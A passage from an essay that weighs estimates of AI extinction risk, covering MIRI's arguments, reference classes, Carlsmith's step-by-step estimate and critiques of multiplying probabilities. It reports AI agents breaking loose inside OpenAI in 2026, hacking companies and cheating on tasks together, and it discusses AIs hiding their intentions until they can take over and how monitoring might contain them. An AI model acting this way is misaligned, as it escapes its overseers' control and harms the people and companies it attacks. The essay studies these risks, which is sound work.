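In reply, MIRI compares superintelligence to, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work ten thousand times faster than normal humans and so do about two centuries of thinking in a week. MIRI accepts that technology would advance more slowly than that because experiments take time, but it expects the AI to find ways to run fewer experiments and to hide its intentions until it could win. If so, people's head start would help them much more against a slightly superhuman AI than against the kind MIRI describes. That head start would also shrink as people handed more of the economy to AI systems.

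### Success and failure by default

People often tell MIRI that the future is too uncertain to justify such confidence. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a forum post by an AI safety researcher, replies by distinguishing tasks that succeed by default from tasks that fail by default. Modern aviation succeeds by default because a crash usually takes several independent failures, such as bad weather, a communication breakdown and a pilot who doesn't follow the checklist correctly. A new computer program usually fails by default because a single remaining bug is enough to crash it. Tasks that fail by default are mostly either first attempts, such as the test launch of a new rocket, or attempts to protect something from a capable adversary, as in computer security. The post argues that aligning the first superintelligence would be both a first attempt and a defense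 against a capable adversary.

Uncertainty has opposite effects on the two kinds of task. A passenger who isn't sure how a plane could crash has no reason to expect a crash. But suppose a company's head of software security thinks its system is almost certainly insecure. It is no comfort that they don't completely understand the system and might be wrong, because that makes them less likely to have made it safe. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a lottery ticket, which doesn't have a 50% chance of winning "because either you win or you don't". He thinks people who expect AI to go well because nobody knows what will happen are making that mistake.

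Bensinger thinks the history of software justifies pessimism even before one considers what is special about AI. Complex programs go wrong in many ways that their makers didn't expect, and surprises are more often bad than good. Versions that withstand attack usually arrive long after versions that merely work. He concedes that a project can need many things to go right at once and still be likely to succeed, as NASA's launches usually do.

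Commenters on the post objected that it assumed what was in dispute. One said that failure is the default only if an accident produces a superintelligence with a random goal, which critics of the doom argument deny. Another agreed that the risk would obviously be very high if historical accidents were the right reference class (the past cases to compare a new one with), but doubted that they were. The post's author replied that the post shouldn't convince a sceptic on its own, and that the case for thinking alignment fails by default had to come from elsewhere.

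That concession limits what the distinction can show. It still shows that uncertainty alone need not lower the estimate, but it doesn't establish whether building superintelligence is more like a first rocket launch or like the next model of airliner. People who disagree about that will go on giving very different estimates.

### Whether the argument fits real systems

MIRI's argument is easiest to accept for an extremely capable AI that relentlessly pursues a fixed goal. Some of the post's readers doubted that the systems people build would be like that. One asked whether they would stick to their goals, and suggested that coherence might decline as intelligence rises. Another thought that a system built from language models that reasoned in English would be easy to inspect, and therefore close to the best case.

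Bensinger argued that the danger doesn't depend on anything mysterious about "agents". He imagines picking a plan at random from all those that would achieve something extremely hard, such as inventing a fast-running computer emulation of a whole human brain. Most of these plans would include gathering resources and removing threats, because both make success more likely, so carrying out a random one would very probably kill everyone. He thinks present training will produce something closer to this random choice than to the plans of brilliant and well-meaning people, though he doesn't think AI systems literally pick plans at random. Some commenters replied that training strongly favours simple solutions. Others agreed but thought a random choice among simple solutions would hardly be safer.

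Events have since supported part of MIRI's case. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents learned to do software tasks that take hours, then began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and hacking other companies in July. Groups of agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. These incidents make it hard to argue that AI built from language models won't work around obstacles. But the argument for extinction also requires systems that keep unwanted goals across tasks and would take over the world to achieve them. The incidents are weaker evidence of that, because an AI that cheats at a task may only be pursuing that task too hard.

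### Only one chance

MIRI says developers will have to solve many alignment problems on the "first critical try". Flying became safe because engineers could study each crash and improve the next plane. AI developers can learn from weaker systems, but not from the failure of an AI that is able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth.

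A period with AI of roughly human ability might make this much easier. If it lasted several years, developers could study how such systems misbehave and set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. Kraus considers this kind of help perhaps the best reason for optimism. But the book argues that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus still finds it hard to rule out an AI capable enough to offer useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder people.

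MIRI's forecast therefore depends partly on how quickly AI overtakes people. Go is one of its best examples of this happening fast, but in chess it took about forty years to get from the first complete programs to Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion in 1997. Yudkowsky argues that slow progress would not remove the problem. He compares AI to a dragon raised by a city. Its keepers could learn a great deal while it was small, but once it could defeat the army, they would still have to apply those lessons correctly on the first try.

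The dragon example shows that some risk would remain, but not that the lessons would probably fail. Engineers often rely on tests whose conditions differ from real use, and how well this works depends on the differences. The worst case is an AI that behaves well only because it can't yet win, since its good behaviour would end just when people could no longer correct it. If developers could detect this pretence, or if training rarely produced it, a gradual approach would be much more promising than MIRI thinks.

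The book also tells a story about an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous maths problem, and takes over the world. Kraus complained in December 2025 that the story assumes an inattentive society, in which Sable's makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI rules, and nobody suspects an AI of the attacks it carries out. Since then, people have noticed AI agents breaking into companies, and more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies have asked for help in controlling the pace of AI development. This supports Kraus's objection, although Yudkowsky and colleagues stress that OpenAI took until the end of July to admit even part of what had happened.

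### Is 90% overconfident?

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that a belief held at 90% is less extreme than it sounds. Well-calibrated people are wrong about one in ten of the things they consider 90% likely, so they regularly change their minds about such things. The post also argues that 90% isn't much harder to reach than 10% for someone who starts from the usual extinction risk of a new technology, which is close to zero. Anyone at 10% already places great trust in arguments about AI in particular. They can't reject 90% merely because the future is hard to predict, since that reason would also have kept them near zero.

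Converting the probabilities to odds shows how far this is true. For someone who starts at 0.01%, reaching 10% means multiplying the odds by about 1,100. Going from 10% to 90% means multiplying them by another 81. So most of the evidence is needed to reach 10%, but getting from there to 90% still takes a good deal. Going from 90% to the 99.5% that Yudkowsky gave the columnist means multiplying the odds by another 22, and the post contains no argument for any figure above 90%.

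Its author offers a plausible way of arriving at 90%. Nearly every detailed scenario ends in extinction, which suggests 99%. The model behind those scenarios is almost certainly wrong somewhere, but most mistakes in it wouldn't lower the risk, because a safety researcher who misunderstands the first superhuman AI is less likely to make it safe. However, there are many possible good surprises, such as strict regulation or a breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work. Each is unlikely, but together they might add up to 10%.

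That calculation allows for surprises but keeps the basic picture. Aryeh Englander pressed Yudkowsky on a deeper form of model error, the chance that the model behind an estimate is itself wrong, in an exchange that *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* reproduces. Englander accepted that uncertainty within MIRI's model might not lower the risk. But other informed people use different models and different reference classes, most of which imply a much lower risk, and giving those models some weight should bring the estimate down:

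P(doom) = w × P(doom if MIRI's model is right) + (1 − w) × P(doom if another model is right)

Suppose MIRI's model gives a 99% probability of catastrophe and the alternatives average 5%. A person who thinks MIRI's model has an even chance of being right then gets 52%. To get 90%, they have to be about 90% sure that the model is right.

Yudkowsky answered that a person can't "milk success out of uncertainty". If inventors have missed some basic obstacle to stable flight, recruiting more optimists with different theories won't make their machine fly. He argued that optimists would turn up however bad the situation was, so a person who always deferred to them could never notice that things had become really bad.

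Yudkowsky is right that the existence of optimists is little evidence of safety, but the existence of MIRI is also little evidence of danger, since there would be pessimists in a safe world too. Englander was asking why Yudkowsky was so sure that his model was better than those of other serious researchers. The flying machine example doesn't justify that confidence, because it simply assumes that the optimists have missed something. MIRI can justify a 90% probability of catastrophe only if its specific arguments about training and goals are much better than its critics' arguments. The general points about lotteries and rockets can't establish that they are.

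### What would lower the estimate

More time before AGI is the simplest thing that would change Bensinger's mind. He wrote that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away. MIRI's own figure assumes that governments do little, so it would no longer apply if there were an effective worldwide halt. MIRI wants the halt to last at least until scientists agree that they can build superintelligence without destroying humanity, which it thinks could take several generations of researchers.

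Technical progress could also lower the estimate, but only if it solved hard problems. Bensinger wants developers to be able to look inside an AI that is designing advanced technology and check, for example, that it is pursuing the intended goal and thinking only about the room it is supposed to work in. MIRI wants a theory that predicts from an AI's behavior in training how it will behave once it has a real chance to take over, and says nobody is close to having one.

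Years of good behaviour by AI systems would do much less to reassure MIRI, because an AI that was waiting for a chance to take control would behave well too. This makes MIRI's view hard to test with the evidence that reassures most other people. But if the break-ins of 2026 are evidence that alignment is failing, then a long period without any, while AI became more capable and had plenty of opportunities, would have to be at least weak evidence that alignment was working.

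## The case for a very low probability

People who put the danger from AI at about 1% or less usually start from the fact that humanity has survived the many earlier technologies that frightened people, and ask what would make AI an exception. Some who argue this way give no figure. Yann LeCun only compares the risk with that of nuclear war, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on such probabilities. The best-known low figure comes from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38%.

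People can arrive at a figure this low because they think superintelligence won't arrive before the deadline, or because they think people could manage it if it did. The superforecasters doubted that AGI would arrive by 2070. When they assumed that it would, their estimates of extinction rose only to roughly 1 or 2%, so they must also have expected people to manage it.

### Is AI that powerful far off?

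The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. AI companies hope that their models will design better successors, but Newport considers this a recycled idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without dealing with the technical problems.

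In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that the field needs a few conceptual breakthroughs before it gets to human-level AI. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which works because there are only so many words, but nobody can predict every detail of the next moment of a video in the same way. LeCun therefore wants systems that learn a "world model", a simplified picture of how things work, and use it to predict the results of possible actions and search for a plan. He also thinks language models have too many gaps, because a system that seemed brilliant can look stupid when given a slightly unfamiliar version of a question.

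The mathematical results of late 2026 are hard to reconcile with the stronger versions of this argument, in which language models can only rearrange what people have already written. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, reports that volunteers certified it within a day, after dozens of people had run its 17 million lines through a computer check. Yudkowsky and Soares had used the same problem to illustrate the abilities of Sable, their fictional AI.

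The proof does not refute Newport's narrower claim, since a system that can prove great theorems may still be far from exceeding people at nearly everything. It is even consistent with LeCun's account. He says in the interview that proofs and programs are unusual because a system can check them and so rate its own attempts, whereas most questions need a human judge. But much of software engineering and AI research can be checked too, and progress there could bring the breakthroughs he wants sooner. In a July talk at a machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan said that AI was advancing very rapidly in both fields.

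LeCun doesn't think human-level AI is very far off. He told his interviewer that he had no doubt machines would one day match people in every domain, and Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he hopes this could happen within five to ten years, though probably with a new design. So the argument that powerful AI is far off can support a low estimate for 2030, but it gives very little support to one that runs to 2100, unless the missing ideas take several decades to find. Someone who gives a low estimate for the whole century needs reasons to think that people could manage powerful AI.

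### The obstacles to killing everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether an AI could wipe out humanity if it tried. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

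Nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all the farmland. Disease is more dangerous, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles.

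However, the team found two methods that might work. An AI could combine several engineered pathogens to approach 100% lethality, though it would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It could also arrange the manufacture of a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. That is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, but it would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

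Either plan would require an AI that aimed at extinction, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep itself running after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks an AI lacking any of these four traits would fail, but that someone might build one with all of them, perhaps without meaning to. He gives no probability and says the idea of AI killing everyone is "not absurd".

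Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control could take centuries to hunt down the last survivors. Human governments have destroyed populations under their rule with much simpler technology. If that is right, the obstacles Vermeer describes protect people mainly against a sudden attack by an AI that doesn't yet control the world. They are good reasons to think extinction is unlikely in the next few years, but much weaker reasons to think disempowerment is unlikely, since it needn't involve killing anyone.

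Another obstacle is that AI depends on people. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people supply AI with its electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligence that understood this dependence would want to keep them alive. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mining and shipping to chip factories and power stations. Robotics is advancing more slowly than software, and each large step towards such an economy would give people a chance to see the danger growing and intervene.

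This argument is strong as long as AI depends on people. Richards and colleagues accept that an AI in a fully automated economy might decide that people were a waste of resources, so the protection would fade as companies automated more. Each checkpoint also helps only if somebody is willing to stop there. If a company gains from every step and its competitors are taking the same steps, people may knowingly go past every checkpoint. And an AI that needed human workers could still take over and keep them working.

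### AI as a normal technology

The most developed account of how people would stay in control is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, first published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They consider AI important, comparing it to electricity and the Industrial Revolution, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and they think AI systems will get power only as fast as people give it to them.

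A new AI method has little effect until someone turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations rearrange themselves around it, all of which takes time. Electric generators brought little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The clues it had learned to use included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

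Narayanan and Kapoor expect this slow process to filter out dangerous systems. Suppose a company tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The company would shut the robot down and redesign it long before trusting a similar system with anything important. To guard against an AI that behaves well in tests but badly later, they rely on protections outside the AI, such as narrow access rights, constant monitoring, automatic cut-offs and simpler AI systems that watch the more capable ones. They focus on preventing AI from gaining power, whereas MIRI assumes that a sufficiently capable AI will gain it and worries about what that AI will want.

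Their argument has survived AI's recent progress better than Newport's because it did not assume that laboratory progress would be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that a breakthrough announced the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. The Riemann proof is an example of the kind of control they have in mind. Nobody could read its 17 million lines, yet people had good reason to trust the result because a computer had checked every step. But there is no such check for whether an AI's business plan is harmless or its intentions are good.

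The break-ins of 2026 fit their view less well. They hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, but some of the agents that caused trouble broke loose inside OpenAI, before slow adoption could filter them out. Still, people noticed, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe, as one would expect if ordinary security and human attention still work.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the job market will still be recognisable in 2035, but argues that the more important question is whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. A gradual change can still be permanent, like the handover of decisions from firms to AI that Growiec and Prettner describe. The reply also says that some of the essay's predictions have already failed or soon will.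 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If the prediction about persuasion fails, that would matter most, because many of the protections they rely on are people.

Accepting the essay isn't enough to justify a probability of 1%, because it describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome and leaves out military AI. A reader who gave their picture a 90% chance of being right, and disaster a one-in-three chance if it is wrong, would put the risk above 3%. Much of the remaining 10% is the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that do the same in turn. The guide argues that this wouldn't remove the outside limits on AI's power, but it admits in a footnote that its view is more likely to be wrong if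 somebody achieves it. In July 2026 Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break of this kind. He takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. He was still making the case in October, on a podcast episode titled *Intelligence Isn't Power* (The Ezra Klein Show, 2026).

### LeCun's safer design

LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe by building it differently. According to Digital Watch, he thinks future systems will be safe by construction, pursuing objectives within built-in guardrails, and he compares the risk to that of flying. A talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes the systems he wants, which would plan their actions "so as to fulfill an objective". Such a system would use its world model to predict the results of various plans and choose one that achieved its objective. A guardrail would be an extra condition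 on that choice, so the system would reject any plan that it predicted would break the condition, however well the plan served the objective. A language model has no such step, and its good behaviour comes from its training.

LeCun's design would be an improvement if people could write the guardrails. But a machine that searches for whatever plan best achieves its objective is also the kind of AI that MIRI fears. Its guardrails would have to rule out harmful plans that no engineer had imagined, and they would work only as well as the system's predictions. The design also wouldn't protect anyone if another kind of AI became powerful first, and the AI that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't use LeCun's design.

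LeCun also has a simpler reason for confidence. Professors often supervise students who are cleverer than they are, and he likewise expects people to direct AI systems that do research: "we will still be their boss". The comparison shows that intelligence alone doesn't decide who is in charge. But students need their professors' approval to graduate, and both live under the same laws. The two sides disagree about whether an AI would have similar reasons to accept direction.

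*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (Axios, May 2026) reports LeCun's complaint that extinction fears are "extremely destructive" and are harming teenagers' mental health. If he is right, people should be careful how they talk about the risk, but the harm is not evidence about how large the risk is.

### Which past cases count

All of these arguments give reasons for treating AI like earlier inventions. If it is like them, a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the risk. When something has not happened in any of n trials, the rule puts its probability in the next trial at 1/(n + 2). Someone who counts 1,000 major inventions, none of which ended humanity, gets about 0.1%, while counting only 100 gives about 1%.

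Hardly any of those inventions could have killed everyone, even if handled as badly as possible. Someone who counts only the few that conceivably could, and thinks there have been three, gets 20%. That number deserves little weight, because with so few cases it mostly reflects Laplace's starting assumption that every rate of disaster is equally likely. But it shows that the estimate depends on which inventions are counted. This is known as the reference-class problem, and it arises because any new case belongs to many classes, which can have very different base rates.

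People who worry about AI often use a reference class of encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one, and they put the base rate of disaster in that class near 100%. Richards and colleagues dispute this. They know of no case, apart from those caused by humans, in which a more intelligent species wiped out a less intelligent one, and they give an example of the reverse. In the Late Devonian period, spreading plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This is a good argument against the idea that the more intelligent species always wins, but it is less reassuring about AI, because the plants would have done this without any hostility, much as MIRI imagines an AI's machinery overheating the planet.

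The base rate for species also depends on whether the outcome is extinction or disempowerment. Most animals that people can outwit are not extinct, so the rate for extinction is well below 100%. But a rate near 100% is fair for disempowerment, because the future of gorillas and most other large wild animals now depends on what people decide to do with their habitats.

A reference class is useful if its members share whatever produces the outcome. Car insurers group drivers by age because age affects how people drive. AI resembles other inventions in that people design it, test it and can withdraw it from sale. It resembles a rival species in that it can act on its own and may come to outthink us. Inventions are the better class if human control over the design decides the outcome, and species are better if the difference in ability does. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MIRI about which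 of these factors is decisive, so neither side can settle the argument by choosing a reference class.

A reference class is also more useful if it is large and if people decide what belongs in it before they look at how the cases turned out. The class of inventions is larger than the class of species that displaced others. Neither contains anything very similar to superintelligence, because no earlier invention could make plans and no earlier species was designed by the one it displaced.

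Someone who is unsure whether inventions or species are the right comparison for AI can give both some weight. Putting 95% weight on inventions, with a base rate of 0.1%, and 5% on species, with a base rate of 100%, gives a probability of about 5%. To stay at 1%, that person has to be about 99% sure that inventions are the right comparison, or have good evidence about AI itself that lowers the estimate.

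Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence than it seems. A fact is evidence against a danger only if it would have been less likely had the danger been real. Nobody had built a superintelligence, so people were just as likely to survive the steam engine whether superintelligence will turn out to be deadly or harmless. World chess champions had never lost a match to a computer before 1997, but that record didn't help predict what would happen once Deep Blue became good enough. Nobody can look back on human extinction, so every generation that checks will find that humanity has survived, whether it was safe or lucky.

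People have repeatedly noticed that a technology was hurting them and made it safer, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe for steamboats, mines and aircraft. This is a good reason to expect people to correct AI's failures too, if the first failures are small enough to leave time to do so.

### How the starting point changes the answer

The choice of reference class matters because it sets a person's prior, the probability they start from before considering evidence about AI itself. Suppose one person starts at 0.1%, having counted a thousand inventions, and another at 20%, having counted three. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so both multiply their odds by ten. The first person's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%, while the second person's rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71%.

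| How much likelier the evidence is if the danger is real | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 0.1% | 20% |
| 10 times | 1% | 71% |
| 100 times | 9% | 96% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 99.6% |

Neither person has made a mistake, and they agree completely about the evidence, yet one still thinks disaster is very unlikely and the other now expects it. Their odds differed by a factor of about 250 at the start and would differ by the same factor in every row. Reassuring evidence would also leave that factor unchanged. Evidence ten times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not would lower the first person's probability to 0.01% and the second's to a little over 2%.

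The forum post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* uses this reasoning, though its author's estimate of 2–20% is higher than the ones defended here. The author starts with the consensus, which a betting site put at 13%, and ignores long lists of arguments because anyone can collect a hundred arguments for anything. Most of the short arguments seem to the author to reword the idea that powerful systems are unpredictable, so the author counts them together as one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds. The post gives the result as 30%, but doubling the odds of a 13% probability gives about 23%. Ignoring the long lists is harder to justify, since a list of a hundred arguments may include a good one.

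People also disagree about how strong the evidence is. LeCun blames the break-ins by AI agents on bad engineering, which would be common whether or not AI was going to end human control, so in his view they should hardly change the odds. Yudkowsky and his colleagues see the same events as early signs of what they predicted. If someone at 0.1% decides that the break-ins are twice as likely if AI is going to end human control, their estimate rises only to 0.2%. Reaching 50% would take about ten independent pieces of evidence of the same strength. Ten break-ins by agents that one company had trained in the same way would not be independent, so they would count for much less.

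## The case for an intermediate probability: estimating step by step

Many people whose estimates fall between a few per cent and 50 per cent reached them by dividing the argument for disaster into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying. This replaces one very hard question with several slightly easier ones, and lets critics identify which answer they dispute. It also avoids having to decide whether to compare AI to inventions or to rival species.

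### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith produced the best-known estimate of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was funding research on AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 and so ruin its long-term prospects. His premises are about APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems, which beat the best humans at some kind of work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each probability in the middle column assumes that the premises above it are true.

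| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
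| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures do most to lower the total. If both were 80%, it would be about 21%.

Carlsmith gave the premise about alignment only 40% because an AI needs to avoid seeking power only in the situations it actually meets, and its owners can limit both those situations and its abilities. He thought that penalising power-seeking during training might help a lot, and that ordinary tests would reveal many failures before anyone deployed a system. An AI could pretend to be safe, but only if it cared about being deployed and could fool people who were watching for deception.

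He doubted the fifth premise because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, and is very far from humanity losing control of the world. He expected serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties, much as nuclear accidents turned some countries away from nuclear power. But those corrections could come too late if AI was improving very quickly, or fail because careful companies kept losing ground to reckless ones.

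The total is very sensitive to these judgements. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess varied between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". He would also have added a percentage point or two for disasters that didn't fit all six premises, such as one caused by an AI built out of curiosity.

In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities of the premises are enough to double the original estimate. Raising each 65% to 75%, the 80% to 92% and each 40% to 46% brings it to just over 10%. Becoming certain of the first two premises would raise it only to 9.9%, the product of the other four.

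Those first two premises look much stronger now than they did in 2021, since companies sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. A reader who accepted Carlsmith's numbers for the other four should therefore put the overall probability closer to 10% than to 5%. The break-ins of 2026 are relevant to the fourth premise. Carlsmith expected quite a few warnings before any trillion-dollar failure, so he thought such a failure would happen only if people responded badly to them.

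The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a similar argument for disempowerment by 2100 in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). Dung's four premises are that people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity; that competition will lead somebody to build it; that some of it will be misaligned, because alignment is hard and many groups will be trying; and that misaligned AI will try to disempower people, because doing so would help it reach most goals. If the premises are equally likely, each needs a probability of just over 84% to make the conclusion more likely than not. This also assumes that an AI capable of disempowering humanity would succeed if it tried, though Carlsmith thought people were more likely to contain a misaligned AI than to lose to it, even after it had done enormous damage.

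### Five chances to avoid disaster

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and listed the things that might prevent disaster. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by the alignment researcher Max Harms, restates them in words that the blogger accepted. The probability given for each one assumes that all the earlier ones on the list have failed.

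| What might prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could decide to seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods and companies use them | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch the AI doing something frightening and ban it worldwide | 60% | 3.2% |
| Advanced AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

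The blogger considers 2.6% an insane risk to take, but feels like "a rosy optimist" compared with others who have studied the subject. The figure excludes catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause, which the blogger thinks are more likely, at 8%. Together the two risks come to about 10%, close to Carlsmith's revised estimate.

The review uses the same arithmetic against MIRI's near-certainty. If five things must all go wrong and each has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance of disaster is 59%. At 80% each it is 33%, and at 50% it is 3%. So a person can think every step of an argument is probably right and still think its conclusion is probably wrong. To be 95% sure of a conclusion that depends on five equally likely steps, they have to be 99% sure of each.

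### How multiplying can mislead

MIRI's researchers have distrusted this kind of calculation for a decade. Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of passing the last two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's method.

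Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply stages make three mistakes. One is using unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones. To estimate the probability of a late stage, they have to imagine that all the earlier stages have happened and account for what they would have learned from that. Silver certainly knew this, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later summary of the idea. But people tend to change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

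Suppose, for example, that three safeguards protect humanity, and the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing in a competent world and a 90% chance in an incompetent one. Someone who doesn't know which world they live in gives each safeguard a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these together gives a 12.5% chance that all three fail. The correct answer is 36.5%, because once one safeguard has failed, the world is probably incompetent, and the chance that the next one fails rises from 50% to 82%.

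People also forget that the same outcome may be reachable without some of the listed stages. Silver's final stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won so many delegates beforehand that it never took place.

Finally, people avoid extreme probabilities. Anyone who won't go above 80% for any one stage will give a ten-stage story at most an 11% chance, even if the story is true. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially prone to this, because 95% sounds arrogant to them. People who want a low number also have a reason to list more stages.

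Several readers of Yudkowsky's post objected to the word "fallacy", because it makes a calculation sound wrong before anyone has found a mistake in it. One passed on a forecaster's recollection that the best participants in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting tournament, divided questions into stages all the time. These readers have a good point, since the multiplication itself is a basic rule of probability and all three mistakes are in the numbers or the choice of stages. Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way seems too strong, because somebody who guesses 5% or 90% directly relies on the same steps without letting anyone examine them.

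Carlsmith tried to guard against the same three dangers. He called his total a lower bound, since disaster could come by other routes. He also rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Bentham's Bulldog also knew about the problem, and replied that each figure in the review already applied only if the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms argues that saying so isn't enough. The blogger expects researchers to solve alignment partly because they can steer an AI's motives with reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour they want. But the estimate of their chances is supposed to apply only if such training has already failed to make AI safe, so the blogger counts the same reason for optimism twice.

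Harms also asks why ordinary training and better methods are separate items. Combined, they have a 91% chance of success, which gives the same total but sounds much bolder than two separate 70% chances. The worldwide ban is a single item, but it requires five things to happen: an AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each of these has an 80% chance, the ban succeeds 33% of the time instead of 60%, and the blogger's total rises from 2.6% to 4.4%.

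Dividing a question into steps can exaggerate a danger too. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable for a year they know nothing about. Over the century, that adds up to a 63% chance of disaster. Nobody has separate knowledge about, say, 2093, so the 63% comes almost entirely from the number of years and a habit of not going above 99%.

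Harms would rather ask only whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether things will be all right if they do. He thinks anyone who believes doom would be less than 5% likely once superintelligence exists is overconfident or uninformed. The blogger's five figures imply 2.9% for AI acting on its own, so on this question they are only a little below the lowest estimate Harms would accept, though Harms himself is far more pessimistic.

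### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne also start from survival. They think stories about AI destroying humanity sound speculative partly because nobody asks sceptics to tell a story about how humanity would survive. *AI Survival Stories* describes four such stories: science never produces AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, people ban such AI, its goals keep it from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable any system that would. They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, because humanity is destroyed only if the holes in all four line up.

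They argue that each story faces a different difficulty. So much money and talent is going into AI that a permanent scientific barrier is doubtful. A ban would need the whole world to give up something every country wants. AI systems might compete with people for resources, or resent people's attempts to control them. The more powerful AI becomes, the more reliable oversight has to be.

The paper gives sample calculations for several imaginary people. Each figure in the first four rows is the chance that that row's safeguard works if the safeguards above it have failed.

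| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
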